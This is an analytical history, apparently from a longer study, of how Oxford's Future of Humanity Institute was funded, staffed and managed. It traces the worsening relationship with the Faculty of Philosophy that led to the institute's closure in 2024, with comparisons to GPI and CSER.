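Sandberg's ranking has limits. He was looking back on an institute that closed with money left over. In 2007, when FHI had three researchers, its staff might have ranked a large grant first. The size of Open Philanthropy's funding also let FHI do things that a donor's patience alone would not have. FHI set up a biosafety team, trained young researchers and grew to about forty people, several of whom later started their own organisations. Donors who give money without conditions also give up the right to complain about the results. Anyone who agrees with Carla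 Cremer that much of FHI's work was poor will not see why a donor should have asked fewer questions.

The advice works best for an institute with a good research group and a slow host university. A donor with £3m could give such an institute £300,000 a year for ten years instead of £1m a year for three. The group would hire fewer people but could keep them longer, and a year's delay in one appointment would not matter much.

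### Depending on a few donors

Two donors provided most of FHI's funding over its history. The Martin School provided more than half of its income in the first decade. After 2014, Open Philanthropy's two grants made up more than four fifths of the large awards, if the whole 2018 gift is counted. Even the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round was not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which contributed to it, although most of the money came from Elon Musk.

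A large donor can fail, as FTX did in 2022. Early that year it had started a grantmaking fund under Beckstead, and the fund quickly became one of the biggest funders of work on existential risk. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. The administrators of the bankruptcy also tried to recover money that grantees had already received, so that it could go to FTX's customers. Effective Ventures eventually agreed to repay about $27m, everything it had received from FTX that year.

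Having to return an old grant would be worse for a university institute than not receiving a promised one. The institute can cancel a job advertisement if a promised grant does not arrive, but it has usually already spent an old grant on salaries, and the university must answer the claim for repayment.

Sandberg's list of FHI's major grants includes none from FTX. The Faculty had frozen both fundraising and hiring in 2020, which made it hard for FHI to accept money from FTX even if FTX offered any. FTX's collapse still hurt institutes that had never dealt with it, because they now had to compete with its former grantees for the remaining money.

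A solvent donor can also change what it funds. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, pays for most of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and to stop entering new ones for a while. FHI had run a programme in one of the fields that Good Ventures declined to enter, digital minds, which covers research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally.

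Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees who had lost support and admitted that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds. It also agreed to consider some proposals in macrostrategy case by case. Macrostrategy, FHI's central subject, is the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-run prospects.

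For more than a year, the largest donor in the field would not fund a topic, but it later became willing to. A nonprofit can mostly adapt to such changes. A university that takes months to appoint someone and then employs them for two or three years may hire into a field just as donors stop funding it.

Having more donors makes an institute less dependent on any one of them, but each extra grant brings its own application, reports and emails. GPI opened with three donors, and its later director said that published grant lists made its income look more concentrated than it was. The added safety also depends on donors not cutting their funding at the same time. Martin, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Musk and Bankman-Fried all made their money in computing, software or cryptocurrency, so a bad year for technology companies could lead several such donors to give less at once.

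Public money is more likely to hold up in such a year, but it is tied to a particular subject. In April 2026 CSER advertised a post on a programme funded by UKRI, with funding until July 2029. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) describes the job as helping the public and civil servants find and use academic research, including by running workshops and training for policymakers. The work is worth doing, and a centre on existential risk has contacts that would help, but CSER is accepting a subject along with the money, much as FHI did with Amlin.

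In 2026, universities can therefore get money for this field from private foundations or public funders. Foundations may share an institute's aims but pay little overhead, while public funders pay more of the overhead and have more say over the topic. Longer funding is available in established subjects. For example, the Oxford medical fellowship mentioned above runs for five years, can continue to eight, and pays for support staff and students. A state that wants its own centre may go further, as New York did at Binghamton.

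### Do donors shape the conclusions?

In December 2021 Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*, a paper on the study of existential risk. They argued that the most influential approach was "techno-utopian". It treats vast technological expansion as humanity's potential, and so counts failure to achieve it as nearly as bad as extinction. They wrote that most people do not share this ideal, and that a small group of similar people should not define the risks for everyone else.

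In a post alongside their paper, Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over it, partly because colleagues feared that funders would punish them and their institutions. They recommended that organisations depend less on effective altruist donors and technology billionaires. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, has also argued that longtermism appeals to the very rich and owes much of its influence to their money.

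Donors can shape a field's opinions without threatening anyone. A foundation gives to people whose work it finds convincing, and those people get jobs, train students and referee papers. Someone who thinks the whole approach is mistaken does not get a grant, and perhaps leaves for another subject. After ten years most experts in the field agree with the donors, and all of them may be sincere.

The suspicion is stronger because Tallinn and Moskovitz, who paid for much of the work on AI risk, both invested in the AI company Anthropic. A critic can say that such donors will prefer research on how to build advanced AI safely to research on whether anyone should build it. This does not fit the record very well, since the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found, organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

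Two grantmakers answered Cremer and Kemp directly. Beckstead wrote that criticism of this kind would not count against anyone in his funding decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, agreed and added that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp about angry funders did not speak for his organisation. These clear public promises would reassure a researcher who was about to publish a critique, but they do less for one who has quietly chosen a safer topic, because nobody, including the funder, knows the critique is missing.

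A better reply is that the institutes did house their critics. Cremer and Kemp both worked inside the field when they wrote their paper, and GPI published Thorstad's criticism of longtermist arguments. There also seems to be no documented case of a donor who stopped funding one of these institutes because of a research finding.

The order of events also counts in the institutes' favor. Bostrom had published his main arguments about extinction by 2003, before any of these donors had paid him, so their money did not produce his conclusion. But the donors did choose this conclusion, out of all those philosophers had reached by then, as one that forty people should work on.

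FHI's records show that the funders who changed what its researchers did were the European Union and an insurance company, neither of which had a stake in longtermism. The donors who shared FHI's outlook left it alone. Sandberg writes that support from a foundation "aligned with FHI's mission" let the institute expand as it thought best. Donors have no reason to interfere with people who already agree with them, so the lack of interference, which a defender will call academic freedom, is little evidence of what would have happened if FHI's researchers had changed their minds.

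Cremer and Kemp's charge is therefore more plausible as a claim about who gets hired and which questions get attention than as a claim that researchers write things they do not believe. An institute can easily reduce the problem by publishing what each donor gave and on what conditions, and by keeping donors away from appointments and research plans. Nothing suggests that the Open Philanthropy employee on GPI's board ever steered the research, but an institute that often agrees with its largest donor would be more credible without one of that donor's employees on its board.

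## Hiring and organising the researchers

Bostrom told Ough that his researchers were like jewels so brilliant that each deserved its own setting. He wanted to arrange the institute around them and keep distractions away. They had no teaching duties, and over the years they felt less pressure to publish in the usual academic ways. They held very few planning meetings and met mostly to discuss an idea or somebody's research, often informally.

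Bostrom wanted generalists. With three researchers, he could not have a specialist for each risk, from nuclear war to superintelligent machines. Sandberg writes that FHI valued interest in other disciplines and useful thoughts on many topics, and cared little about credentials or whether people stayed within their field. FHI's job advertisements drew many applicants, but the staff often found them too attached to one narrow subject and not curious about how it connected to other topics.

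### Short contracts

FHI gave its researchers contracts of two or three years. Sandberg says this was because firing people is "basically impossible" at Oxford, so the institute could take a chance on someone unusual only by offering a short contract. He guesses that it offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired.

FHI was not necessarily disappointed in the other 70%. Oxford ties externally funded contracts to their funding, so some jobs would have ended when their grants did. Sandberg may also have counted people on FHI's training programme, many of whom had expected to stay only two years.

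Turnover at FHI was high. Suppose an institute has 20 researchers on two-year contracts, and ten of the contracts end each year. If three of those ten people stay, the institute must hire seven more to remain the same size. If it hires nobody for two years, it is left with six researchers. This is why the 2020 hiring freeze harmed FHI much more than it would have harmed a department of permanent lecturers.

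Sandberg thinks short contracts also selected for people who loved the work over people who wanted a career. They probably did, but they must also have selected for people who could risk losing the job. Someone with young children, or a partner employed elsewhere, risks more by moving to Oxford for two years than a single 26-year-old does. FHI could not offset this with higher salaries, because it had to pay new staff on Oxford's pay scales however generous the donor was.

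Because the appointment panels preferred conventional academics, someone who had skipped the PhD and spent those years reading about existential risk would also have had less chance of being hired, despite knowing more about the job. FHI then wanted the academics it hired to care little about the discipline in which they had just succeeded. In *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at FHI, says that most of his colleagues had done a PhD in something fairly unrelated before switching to the institute's subjects.

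### Training people from scratch

Cotton-Barratt did not think several years on an unrelated PhD was the ideal preparation, so in 2018 he started the Research Scholars Programme as a more direct route. It paid people a salary for two years to explore what was worth working on. The Future of Humanity Institute advertised around six posts, and nine scholars started that October.

The programme relaxed the usual academic criteria. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, applicants could still be finishing a first degree, and graduates did not need top marks. Sandberg's complaint that FHI could not hire people without a conventional background must therefore apply mainly to its ordinary research jobs. Applicants listed questions they were curious about and projects that might be valuable, then described two projects in more detail, including their biggest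 concerns about each. Those who passed this stage did a trial task and an interview.

FHI's Research Scholars Programme received about 150 applications for its first nine places and about 250 for the next ten, according to *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, a post by the programme's project manager. The selectors already knew just over half of the people they chose, which is still fairly open for a field in which so many people had worked together.

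Scholars could do up to four six-week projects a year, each with a supervisor, and a longer one in their second year. They met an adviser every fortnight and chose their own board to review their progress each quarter. But they decided for themselves how to spend most of their time, and the project manager's post quotes about eleven of the nineteen scholars on this. Several liked the freedom best. One, who had studied mathematics, found it much harder than expected. Mathematicians could at least tell whether a proof was valid, whereas a scholar at FHI could choose any method from any discipline and have little idea whether the work was going well. A philosopher felt academically isolated and missed having senior people who knew the subject, and a scholar from another specialism agreed.

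These comments are more informative than most such testimonials because the project manager published the complaints even while recruiting. They also show the drawback of training generalists. Ordinary doctoral students can feel lost too, but they have supervisors who know what a good thesis in the subject looks like. Hardly anyone knew what good work on FHI's questions looked like.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* lists what the first ten scholars to leave did next. Three took jobs at FHI, where one helped lead the biotechnology team, another joined the AI safety team and the third managed the scholars' programme. The others included a think-tank analyst, a postdoc at another Oxford institute, two people going on to further degrees and the founder of a new research organisation with a $200,000 grant. The remaining two kept their plans private.

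The programme's effect on its scholars is hard to judge because it rejected more than nine in ten applicants, and those it accepted would probably have done well anyway. In *AMA* (Cotton-Barratt, 2020), a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, Cotton-Barratt said that his team was comparing scholars with applicants who had narrowly missed out. He could imagine the programme proving useless, perhaps because ordinary academic pressure is "surprisingly helpful" for motivation or because the scholars' community was too inward-looking. The team did not plan to publish the individual results, to protect the scholars' privacy.

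FHI considered students for its doctoral scholarships only after they had applied to an Oxford department in the normal way and been offered a place, according to the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*. The department assessed their ability to do a doctorate, leaving FHI to judge whether the topic mattered for humanity's long-term prospects. FHI could therefore bring in computer scientists and economists without asking philosophers to appoint them.

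The shortest route into FHI was a summer fellowship. *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020* reports that about 300 people applied and 27, from undergraduates to postdocs, took part remotely for six weeks. Most had a mentor from FHI or an organisation such as CSER or OpenAI. Research scholars could also be mentors, which gave recent beginners some practice at supervising.

Donors liked FHI's training of researchers. The training programme was among the largest parts of Open Philanthropy's 2018 gift (*Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*). In 2020 the foundation added $939,263 for doctoral students (*Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*) and about £1.3m for future scholars (*Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*). It recommended a further $3.1m for early-career researchers in 2021. By then, Oxford had restricted the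 hiring that such grants were meant to fund.

### From four people to forty

FHI began with a director and three researchers, few enough that each could easily know what the other three were doing. In a group of forty, there are 780 pairs of people instead of six, so somebody has to decide who needs to know what.

FHI did not change enough to cope with this. Sandberg writes that it gave very little weight to structure, planning and hierarchy, and that this sometimes backfired. When money arrived after 2014, researchers could set up their own groups with wide autonomy. That was good for research, but only the director could settle questions that affected everyone, such as which posts to fill first or how to deal with the Faculty.

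Bostrom was hard to reach. He arrived in the afternoon and worked into the small hours, and staff mostly caught him in the kitchen while he made a vegetable smoothie. Tanya Singh, his executive assistant for part of her five years at FHI, told Ough that she had knocked on Bostrom's door only seven or eight times.

Newcomers also had no written account of how the institute expected its work to do good. Cotton-Barratt said in 2020 that FHI had even less of an explicit theory about this than his own programme did. He guessed that Bostrom shared his worry that a written version would be cruder than what people really thought. That worry is reasonable, and having nothing in writing does little harm when four people talk every day. But in a group of forty, a researcher in one team may have no way to find out why another team exists unless someone has written it down.

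Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 in a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read the letter, describes it as serious but gently worded. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that he delegated badly and was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also thought Bostrom had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the University.

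The letter reached the Faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it there. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", a product of effective altruists' extreme openness, and that it had set FHI back administratively by about a year. He may be right about the harm done by the Faculty seeing the letter, but that does not answer the criticisms in it. Sandberg, who stayed until the end and admires Bostrom, agrees with some of them. He writes that a growing institute has to replace its informal structure without creating too much bureaucracy or failing to delegate, and that "in my opinion we somewhat failed".

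In Bostrom's defence, long stretches of undisturbed work allowed him to write *Superintelligence*, and the book brought in many of the donors who paid for FHI's growth. If he had spent those years in meetings, the institute might have stayed much smaller. But his need for undisturbed time was also a good reason to have someone else manage it. Senior staff discussed having Bostrom direct the research while a chief executive ran the institute, but never put the plan into practice.

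FHI's dependence on its director, Bostrom, became dangerous in 2023, when the University suspended him during an investigation. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute. Ough heard that the University had forbidden Bostrom to contact them, and that it also refused to talk to them because such matters were for the director.

### The people who ran the office

FHI's researchers could avoid distractions only because its operations staff handled them. Singh joined in 2017 with an engineering degree, an MBA, and experience in consulting and e-commerce. In *Tanya Singh on ending the operations management bottleneck in effective altruism* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), she describes the job as the hardest she had ever had.

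She arrived as a temporary administrator in a team of five. Within a few months the others had all moved to different roles, and for five or six months she was almost the only operations person for about twenty people. She answered Bostrom's email, booked his travel and arranged his interviews. She also ran the hiring process and looked after the website for a time. Her colleagues were kind about the delays, but she felt that anything that didn't get done was her fault.

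Singh distinguished administration, by which she meant putting forms through a system you cannot change, from operations, which includes working out how much has to go through that system. FHI could not change Oxford's procedures, so someone who knew which tasks could avoid them was very valuable. That person also had to persuade University staff to help, and Singh remarked that the staff did not think FHI was saving the world.

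Bostrom has said that even FHI's researchers probably didn't appreciate this work. In a statement that Sandberg reprints, he recalls Andrew Snyder-Beattie clearing his in-tray at weekends and Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, volunteering for the most junior office tasks. He also says Singh worked "literal 21 or 22 hour workdays" for weeks on end. Nobody could keep that up for long, and Ough says only that she sometimes worked 22-hour days. Singh admitted in 2018 that some of her extra hours had achieved nothing. Even so, an institute is understaffed if it needs anything like this from its staff.

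Sandberg advises future founders to hire curious people for operations jobs. At FHI, most of the really successful operations staff joined in research discussions and helped to write papers, so they understood which tasks mattered. But such people have many other career options, including research. Singh argued that staff who believe in the mission stay longer, but the team she joined broke up within months.

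She also warned that when someone leaves, their knowledge and working relationships go too. She left in June 2022, and the Faculty lent FHI an administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. By that autumn the institute's seminars were tailing off. Her departure was not the only cause, since many researchers had also left by then, but a part-time replacement could hardly have known how she had got things done at Oxford for five years.

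Donors tried to help by paying for support through organisations outside the universities. Open Philanthropy lists $400,000 for FHI's administration and operations, which it paid through Effective Ventures rather than Oxford. It also recommended $403,890 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to support CHAI. This separate charity had built websites and coordinated events for the centre, and could hire contractors for it. A charity like this can hire a software developer without going through a university's hiring process, but it cannot approve the university's own contracts or payments.

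### Economists and philosophers at GPI

GPI avoided several of these problems by hiring within established disciplines, mostly early-career philosophers and economists. Their next employers would probably judge them by their journal papers, so they had a strong reason to write them regardless of GPI's own requirements. The Faculty also valued journal papers. Ough calls GPI "less zany" than FHI and easier for other academics to understand.

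Its researchers could also return to ordinary departments more easily, and someone with a permanent job elsewhere risks little by joining a temporary institute. Eva Vivalt, an economist who succeeded Greaves, wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was on leave from the University of Toronto and would return there in the autumn to teach. One of the economists she planned to work with was on leave from Exeter, and another was visiting from Warwick.

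Vivalt wanted more mentoring for early-career researchers because academic careers are competitive. GPI already had a fellowship for people who had not yet started a doctorate. She also planned a loose network of economists who would stay at their own universities. Unlike FHI's scholars, these economists would have colleagues who could tell them whether their work met the standards of their field.

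GPI covered a narrower range than FHI, because a group that hires people for their standing in two disciplines will usually be slower to enter a third. Vivalt hoped to expand into psychology and was still looking into what GPI's philosophers and economists could usefully say about AI, while FHI had already built teams for AI safety and biosafety.

### A junior director at CSER

As CSER's executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh had much less authority than Bostrom had at FHI. He took the job somewhat reluctantly, with Bostrom's encouragement, when he was still far from being a professor. Above him was a board of senior professors, most of whom, by his account, did not work in the field and saw it quite differently from him. The founder whose views were closest to his own chose not to take an active part, which he thought was sensible.

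He could therefore run the centre but not decide its purpose. He has described his job as carrying out a shared vision that he was only one of many people to influence. By 2015 he saw how much this might limit him, and he talked to Bostrom about resigning. Bostrom persuaded him that he would do the most good by staying and giving what direction he could. He later developed one of several separate programmes at the Leverhulme Centre, so he was again in charge of only part of the centre's work.

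Ó hÉigeartaigh gave this account while answering someone who had attacked his record at Cambridge, so he had a reason to stress how little he controlled. But his account fits the division of work at CSER's founding. Being junior was probably only part of the difficulty, since Bostrom was only a postdoc when he founded FHI. FHI, however, was Bostrom's own project, and the surviving accounts mention no board of professors above him.

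A board has advantages too. It can correct a director who neglects part of the job, which nobody at FHI seems to have been able to do, and the centre can keep running if one person leaves. CSER's board might have kept these advantages even if it had given its director more say over the research, but professors who lend their names to a new centre may not want someone much younger to decide what it studies.

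Ó hÉigeartaigh now thinks that to realise his own vision, he should have stayed in research, become a professor and started something smaller a little later. That would have been better for him, but perhaps not for CSER, which needed someone willing to run it before having the standing to lead it.

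## Keeping the support of the host university

Bostrom could shield his researchers from Oxford's administration, but FHI still depended on it because every contract and payment went through the Faculty of Philosophy. By all the accounts Ough gathered, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the Faculty, and for years this did no obvious harm. But in 2020 the Faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money, and in April 2024 Oxford closed the institute.

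Former staff have written a good deal about the conflict, though they disagree about who was to blame. The Faculty's side is almost entirely missing. Chris Timpson, who became its chair in 2018, declined to comment to Ough, and the University answered Ough's detailed questions with a short general statement. The main events are not in dispute, but nearly every claim about the Faculty's motives is inference.

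### Early friction

When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came to FHI in 2011, his new colleagues blamed the Faculty's head of administration for most of what they could not do. Ó hÉigeartaigh set out to get to know the man, whom he remembers as Tom, and the two began meeting once a month to go through what FHI wanted to do and how to do it.

Nearly all of it turned out to be possible, though sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been skipping or tell somebody who needed to know. Skipping procedures had made a lot of extra work for Tom. Once FHI stopped doing that, he regularly worked overtime to help it meet deadlines, and one Easter Monday he helped with a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

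This account comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh, who solved the problem himself, and Tom might tell it differently. FHI was also small then, and the arrangement depended on two people who got along. In the forum discussion of Sandberg's history, Ó hÉigeartaigh says only that he "semi-rescued" relations with the Faculty and the Martin School, perhaps temporarily. But if his account is even roughly right, the Faculty's rules did not by themselves prevent FHI from working.

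FHI's other offences were small. The University reproved staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. According to Ough, FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the Faculty paying the monthly bill. But each lapse had to be dealt with by the same small office that handled FHI's job advertisements and grants.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks FHI confused independence in research with independence in other matters. He admires Bostrom for refusing to let others decide what the institute should think about. But he says Bostrom was just as stubborn about things with no bearing on research, from fonts to expensive cups, and that FHI treated too many of its dealings with the University as battles to win. These battles took time and used up goodwill that FHI needed for more important requests.

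Another former staff member told Ough that Bostrom is, contrary to his reputation, "an extreme stickler for rules". Both descriptions could be true, since someone can argue about the forms and still obey every official order.

The best-known complaint from FHI's side is about the 308 emails that gave the office its joke unit, the "Oxford". Carrick Flynn, one of FHI's administrators, has confirmed that the emails were his and that the number is not an exaggeration. At three minutes each, they would have taken about 15 hours. The exchange must also have taken time at the other end, so the Faculty had its own reason to want fewer such emails.

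### A new chair and a bigger institute

Several FHI staff told Ough that relations worsened when Timpson became chair. They may be right, but a lot else changed in 2018. Open Philanthropy made its largest gift, FHI started its programmes for research scholars and doctoral students, and GPI opened in the same Faculty and needed staff of its own. The office would have had much more work under any chair who took over then, and that chair might have introduced new rules in response.

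A commenter on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* had heard that the trouble came largely from this growth, because the AI governance team and the scholars' programme hired many junior people and the University disliked this. Another commenter replied that this was misleading, or at most a small part of the explanation. The claim is hearsay, but it is consistent with Sandberg's remark that the Faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring.

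Bostrom thinks the new procedures had a different purpose. He told Ough that by 2019 or 2020 there were more rules and limitations, all meant "to throw sand into the gears".

### The freeze

The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in late 2020, according to Ough, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also gives 2020 in its closing statement. An employee who started in October 2021 thought the freeze had begun that year, but their job offer dated from late 2020, so the Faculty may have let existing offers stand. The Research Scholars Programme tried to recruit a new group in January 2021 and could not. Ough writes that the freeze occasionally lifted for a short time when FHI negotiated an exception.

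Some outsiders later assumed this was part of a general pause in hiring during the pandemic. But the employee who started in 2021 said it applied specifically to FHI, while GPI kept recruiting.

The ban on fundraising puzzled people more than the ban on hiring. The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on the news of FHI's closure, called the fundraising ban extremely unusual and asked whether the University had hurt its own finances for the sake of academic politics. An anonymous commenter replied that FHI had at least £10m in the bank in 2020, a guess based on Sandberg's statement that much of the 2018 gift remained unspent. Nobody has published the accounts.

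The reply does suggest an innocent explanation, which is that the Faculty was limiting its workload and not punishing anyone. A faculty gains little from new grants if it cannot fill the posts it already has money for. Each grant also brings contracts to issue, reports to write and possibly redundancy pay when it ends.

Every former FHI staff member Ough spoke to rejected this, believing that the Faculty designed the freeze and related measures to throttle the institute. They saw the effects of the measures but were not in the meetings where they were decided. One of Bostrom's anonymous critics wrote in 2023 that the Faculty meant the freeze to last until FHI had sorted out its administrative problems. If so, FHI had some chance of ending the freeze, but no list of the problems it had to fix has become public.

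### The appeal to the vice-chancellor

FHI then tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to suggest to the vice-chancellor, who runs the University, that the institute should have more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this was poorly received. He gives no date, but he recounts it before he describes the events of August 2021. Neither the foundation's words nor the vice-chancellor's answer is public.

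The attempt made sense from FHI's side. Open Philanthropy had given the largest donation in the Faculty's history and could fairly ask why so much of it was unused. But the appeal was in effect a complaint to the Faculty's superiors that the Faculty was doing its job badly. Because it came from a donor, even a polite request could have sounded like a threat to stop giving. A vice-chancellor has good reason not to let donors decide how the University organises its departments, because the next donor will want the same. It is unknown whether anyone at Oxford reasoned this way.

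The appeal also reduced FHI's bargaining power, because afterwards the Faculty had much less reason to worry that someone senior might overrule it.

In August 2021, Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote Bostrom a resignation letter that eventually reached the Faculty. According to a colleague who read it, he blamed FHI's inability to hire or raise money on its "unreasonably bad" relationship with the Faculty. The Faculty therefore had written evidence that one of FHI's own senior people thought FHI had handled the relationship badly.

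The Faculty formally reviewed FHI in early 2022. The employee who had started the previous October never heard the outcome. Oxford also consulted Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had long since moved to Cambridge, about FHI's position and options, probably for the same review. He says he was still working with Oxford that year to find a solution. Sandberg mentions in an appendix on the institute's changing goals that FHI also lost the ability to update its website in 2022.

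### Plans to move

FHI's senior staff considered several alternatives to their existing arrangement at Oxford, none of which happened. They talked about joining a college and discussed a transfer with the Faculty of Physics. They also considered leaving the University, or having a chief executive take over management from Bostrom.

The physics department would have been an odd intellectual home for FHI, but perhaps a good administrative one, because physicists are used to large grants and to teams of researchers on temporary contracts. FHI staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the transfer. Ough reports this suspicion but gives no evidence for it. The physics department may simply have been unwilling to take on the redundancy risk and a history of quarrels for the sake of researchers who mostly did no physics.

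FHI could have left Oxford without finding a new host, as its AI governance team did in 2021. The rest of the institute stayed because the staff valued the connection with the University. Appointing a chief executive would have been the least disruptive option, but under the freeze FHI needed the Faculty's agreement to hire one from outside.

Delay made every plan harder to carry out. In 2019, a new host would have gained a famous institute with about forty people and millions to spend. By June 2022, FHI had shrunk back to its 2017 size and still could not hire freely.

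### The 1996 email

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Émile Torres was likely to publish an email that Bostrom had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In a discussion about blunt ways of speaking, he had written that Black people were more stupid than white people. He added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and he used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear it. Bostrom said he had apologised within a day of sending it.

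Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January and apologised again, repudiating it as "disgusting". He wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity. He said it was outside his expertise whether genes also contributed to differences between groups. Many readers thought he should have rejected a genetic explanation outright.

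The University condemned the views in the FHI director's email and suspended him while it and the Faculty investigated. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which shared FHI's building, also condemned his words. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, resigned from FHI and publicly criticised the director's attitude.

In August 2023 a representative of the University wrote to Bostrom, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted that his apology was sincere. He went back to work, but for months FHI had lacked the only person who could negotiate for it.

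The email cannot have started the conflict, because by January 2023 the freeze had lasted for more than two years and the Faculty had reviewed FHI a year earlier. It is much harder to say whether it affected the decision to close the institute. Bostrom says the University told him, when he asked, that it had not, and Oxford has not contradicted him. But Oxford had just cleared him over the email and could hardly cite it as a reason for closing his institute, so its denial is weak evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh seems about right that the affair cannot have won FHI any allies, but that relations were already very bad.

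### Closure

In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. The contracts all had end dates, so the Faculty could let them expire. Short contracts had let FHI take chances on unusual people, but they also made the institute easy to close.

In March 2024, a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI in 2019, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Hammond told Ough that he was not surprised to hear it that way. FHI closed on 16 April. Bostrom said the closure was a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to let it "bleed out".

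In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. The University said publicly that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It also praised FHI's contribution to the field. According to Bostrom, the University said privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

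FHI and the University both say that the administration could not cope with FHI. FHI's staff mostly think the administration was slow and unwilling to change, while the University has never said publicly whether it thought FHI made unnecessary work.

Lack of capacity explains the 2020 freeze better than it explains the closure. FHI was at its largest just before the pandemic, when an overworked office might well have needed a pause. By late 2023 the office had far fewer people at FHI to look after. A small institute with a long-running dispute and a recently suspended director can still take up a lot of senior people's time, but that is a different problem from having too many contracts to process.

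### Two insiders who disagree

Flynn and Ó hÉigeartaigh both had the job of dealing with the Faculty, but they disagree about who was to blame for FHI's closure. Flynn wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it" and that the operations staff had damaged their health over years of trying to keep it alive. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the biggest single cause was probably Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship, which he called "garden variety incompetence". He had taken the phrase from another commenter, who had used it in a list of Oxford's possible faults. He later said he would normally have put it less bluntly, but he stood by the claim.

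He thinks Oxford behaved very badly at times, but that its bureaucracy was about what anyone should expect from a very old organisation with more than 10,000 employees. He argues that because Bostrom knew this, chose to be there and benefited from Oxford's name, Bostrom should have learned to work within the rules or taken the institute elsewhere.

The two men may disagree partly because they were at FHI at different times. Ó hÉigeartaigh spent about four years there from 2011, when it was small and he could still resolve problems at a monthly meeting. Flynn was there when the AI governance programme began in 2017 and FHI was growing fast. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledges that by the end both sides may have been too angry for his methods to work.

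In his history of FHI, Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also writes that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics to form a stable relationship with its host. He says it several times made serious mistakes in dealing with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would take a message. Sandberg stayed to the end and is loyal to the institute, so these admissions carry more weight than his complaints about the Faculty.

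### The comparison with GPI

GPI belonged to the same Faculty under the same chair, and it kept hiring after FHI could not.

| | FHI | GPI |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the Faculty | 2005 | 2018 |
| Offices from 2021 | Trajan House | Trajan House |
| Major donor | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy |
| Researchers' fields | Philosophy, AI, biology, politics and others | Mainly philosophy and economics |
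| Typical work | Books, reports, policy advice, papers | Journal papers |
| Hiring after 2020 | By negotiated exception | Continued |

This makes several explanations of the freeze less likely. The pandemic affected both institutes. If the Faculty had been unable or unwilling to employ people on outside grants, GPI could not have recruited either. Dislike of effective altruism does not explain much, because GPI had closer ties to the movement than FHI did and employed one of its founders. Timpson may have been hostile to FHI, but he does not seem to have been hostile to every institute that wrote about the far future.

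Within four months of FHI's closure, Oxford announced a new lab in the same Faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing, so the Faculty had no general objection to the subject.

The remaining explanations all concern something particular to FHI, and comparing it with GPI cannot distinguish between them. GPI wrote the kind of papers that philosophers value and hired people whom philosophers could judge. It was only two years old when the freeze began, so it had no long history of quarrels. Its managers could also see what was happening to FHI and try not to repeat it. Any one of these differences might be enough to explain why the two institutes fared differently.

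The two cases were not independent either. If the Faculty's office could handle only a certain number of appointments a year, stopping FHI's would have left more time for GPI's. GPI's hiring would then show which institute the Faculty preferred, but not that it could have served both. GPI also closed in July 2025, despite its better relations in 2021.

The AI governance team is another comparison, because it kept many of its people when it left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg says it went on to great success as an independent organisation, which suggests that the team itself was not unmanageable. But it left both the Faculty's rules and Bostrom's management at the same time, so Flynn and Ó hÉigeartaigh could each cite its success as support for their own views.

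### Why the two were badly matched

FHI and the Faculty could have quarrelled even if everyone involved had been patient and polite, because the Faculty valued papers in good journals while FHI valued ideas that might change what people did. Toby Ord's advice to the United Nations on future generations was exactly the kind of work FHI existed to do, but it gave the Faculty little that its own profession would recognise. FHI's researchers also did not teach, so they could not earn goodwill that way.

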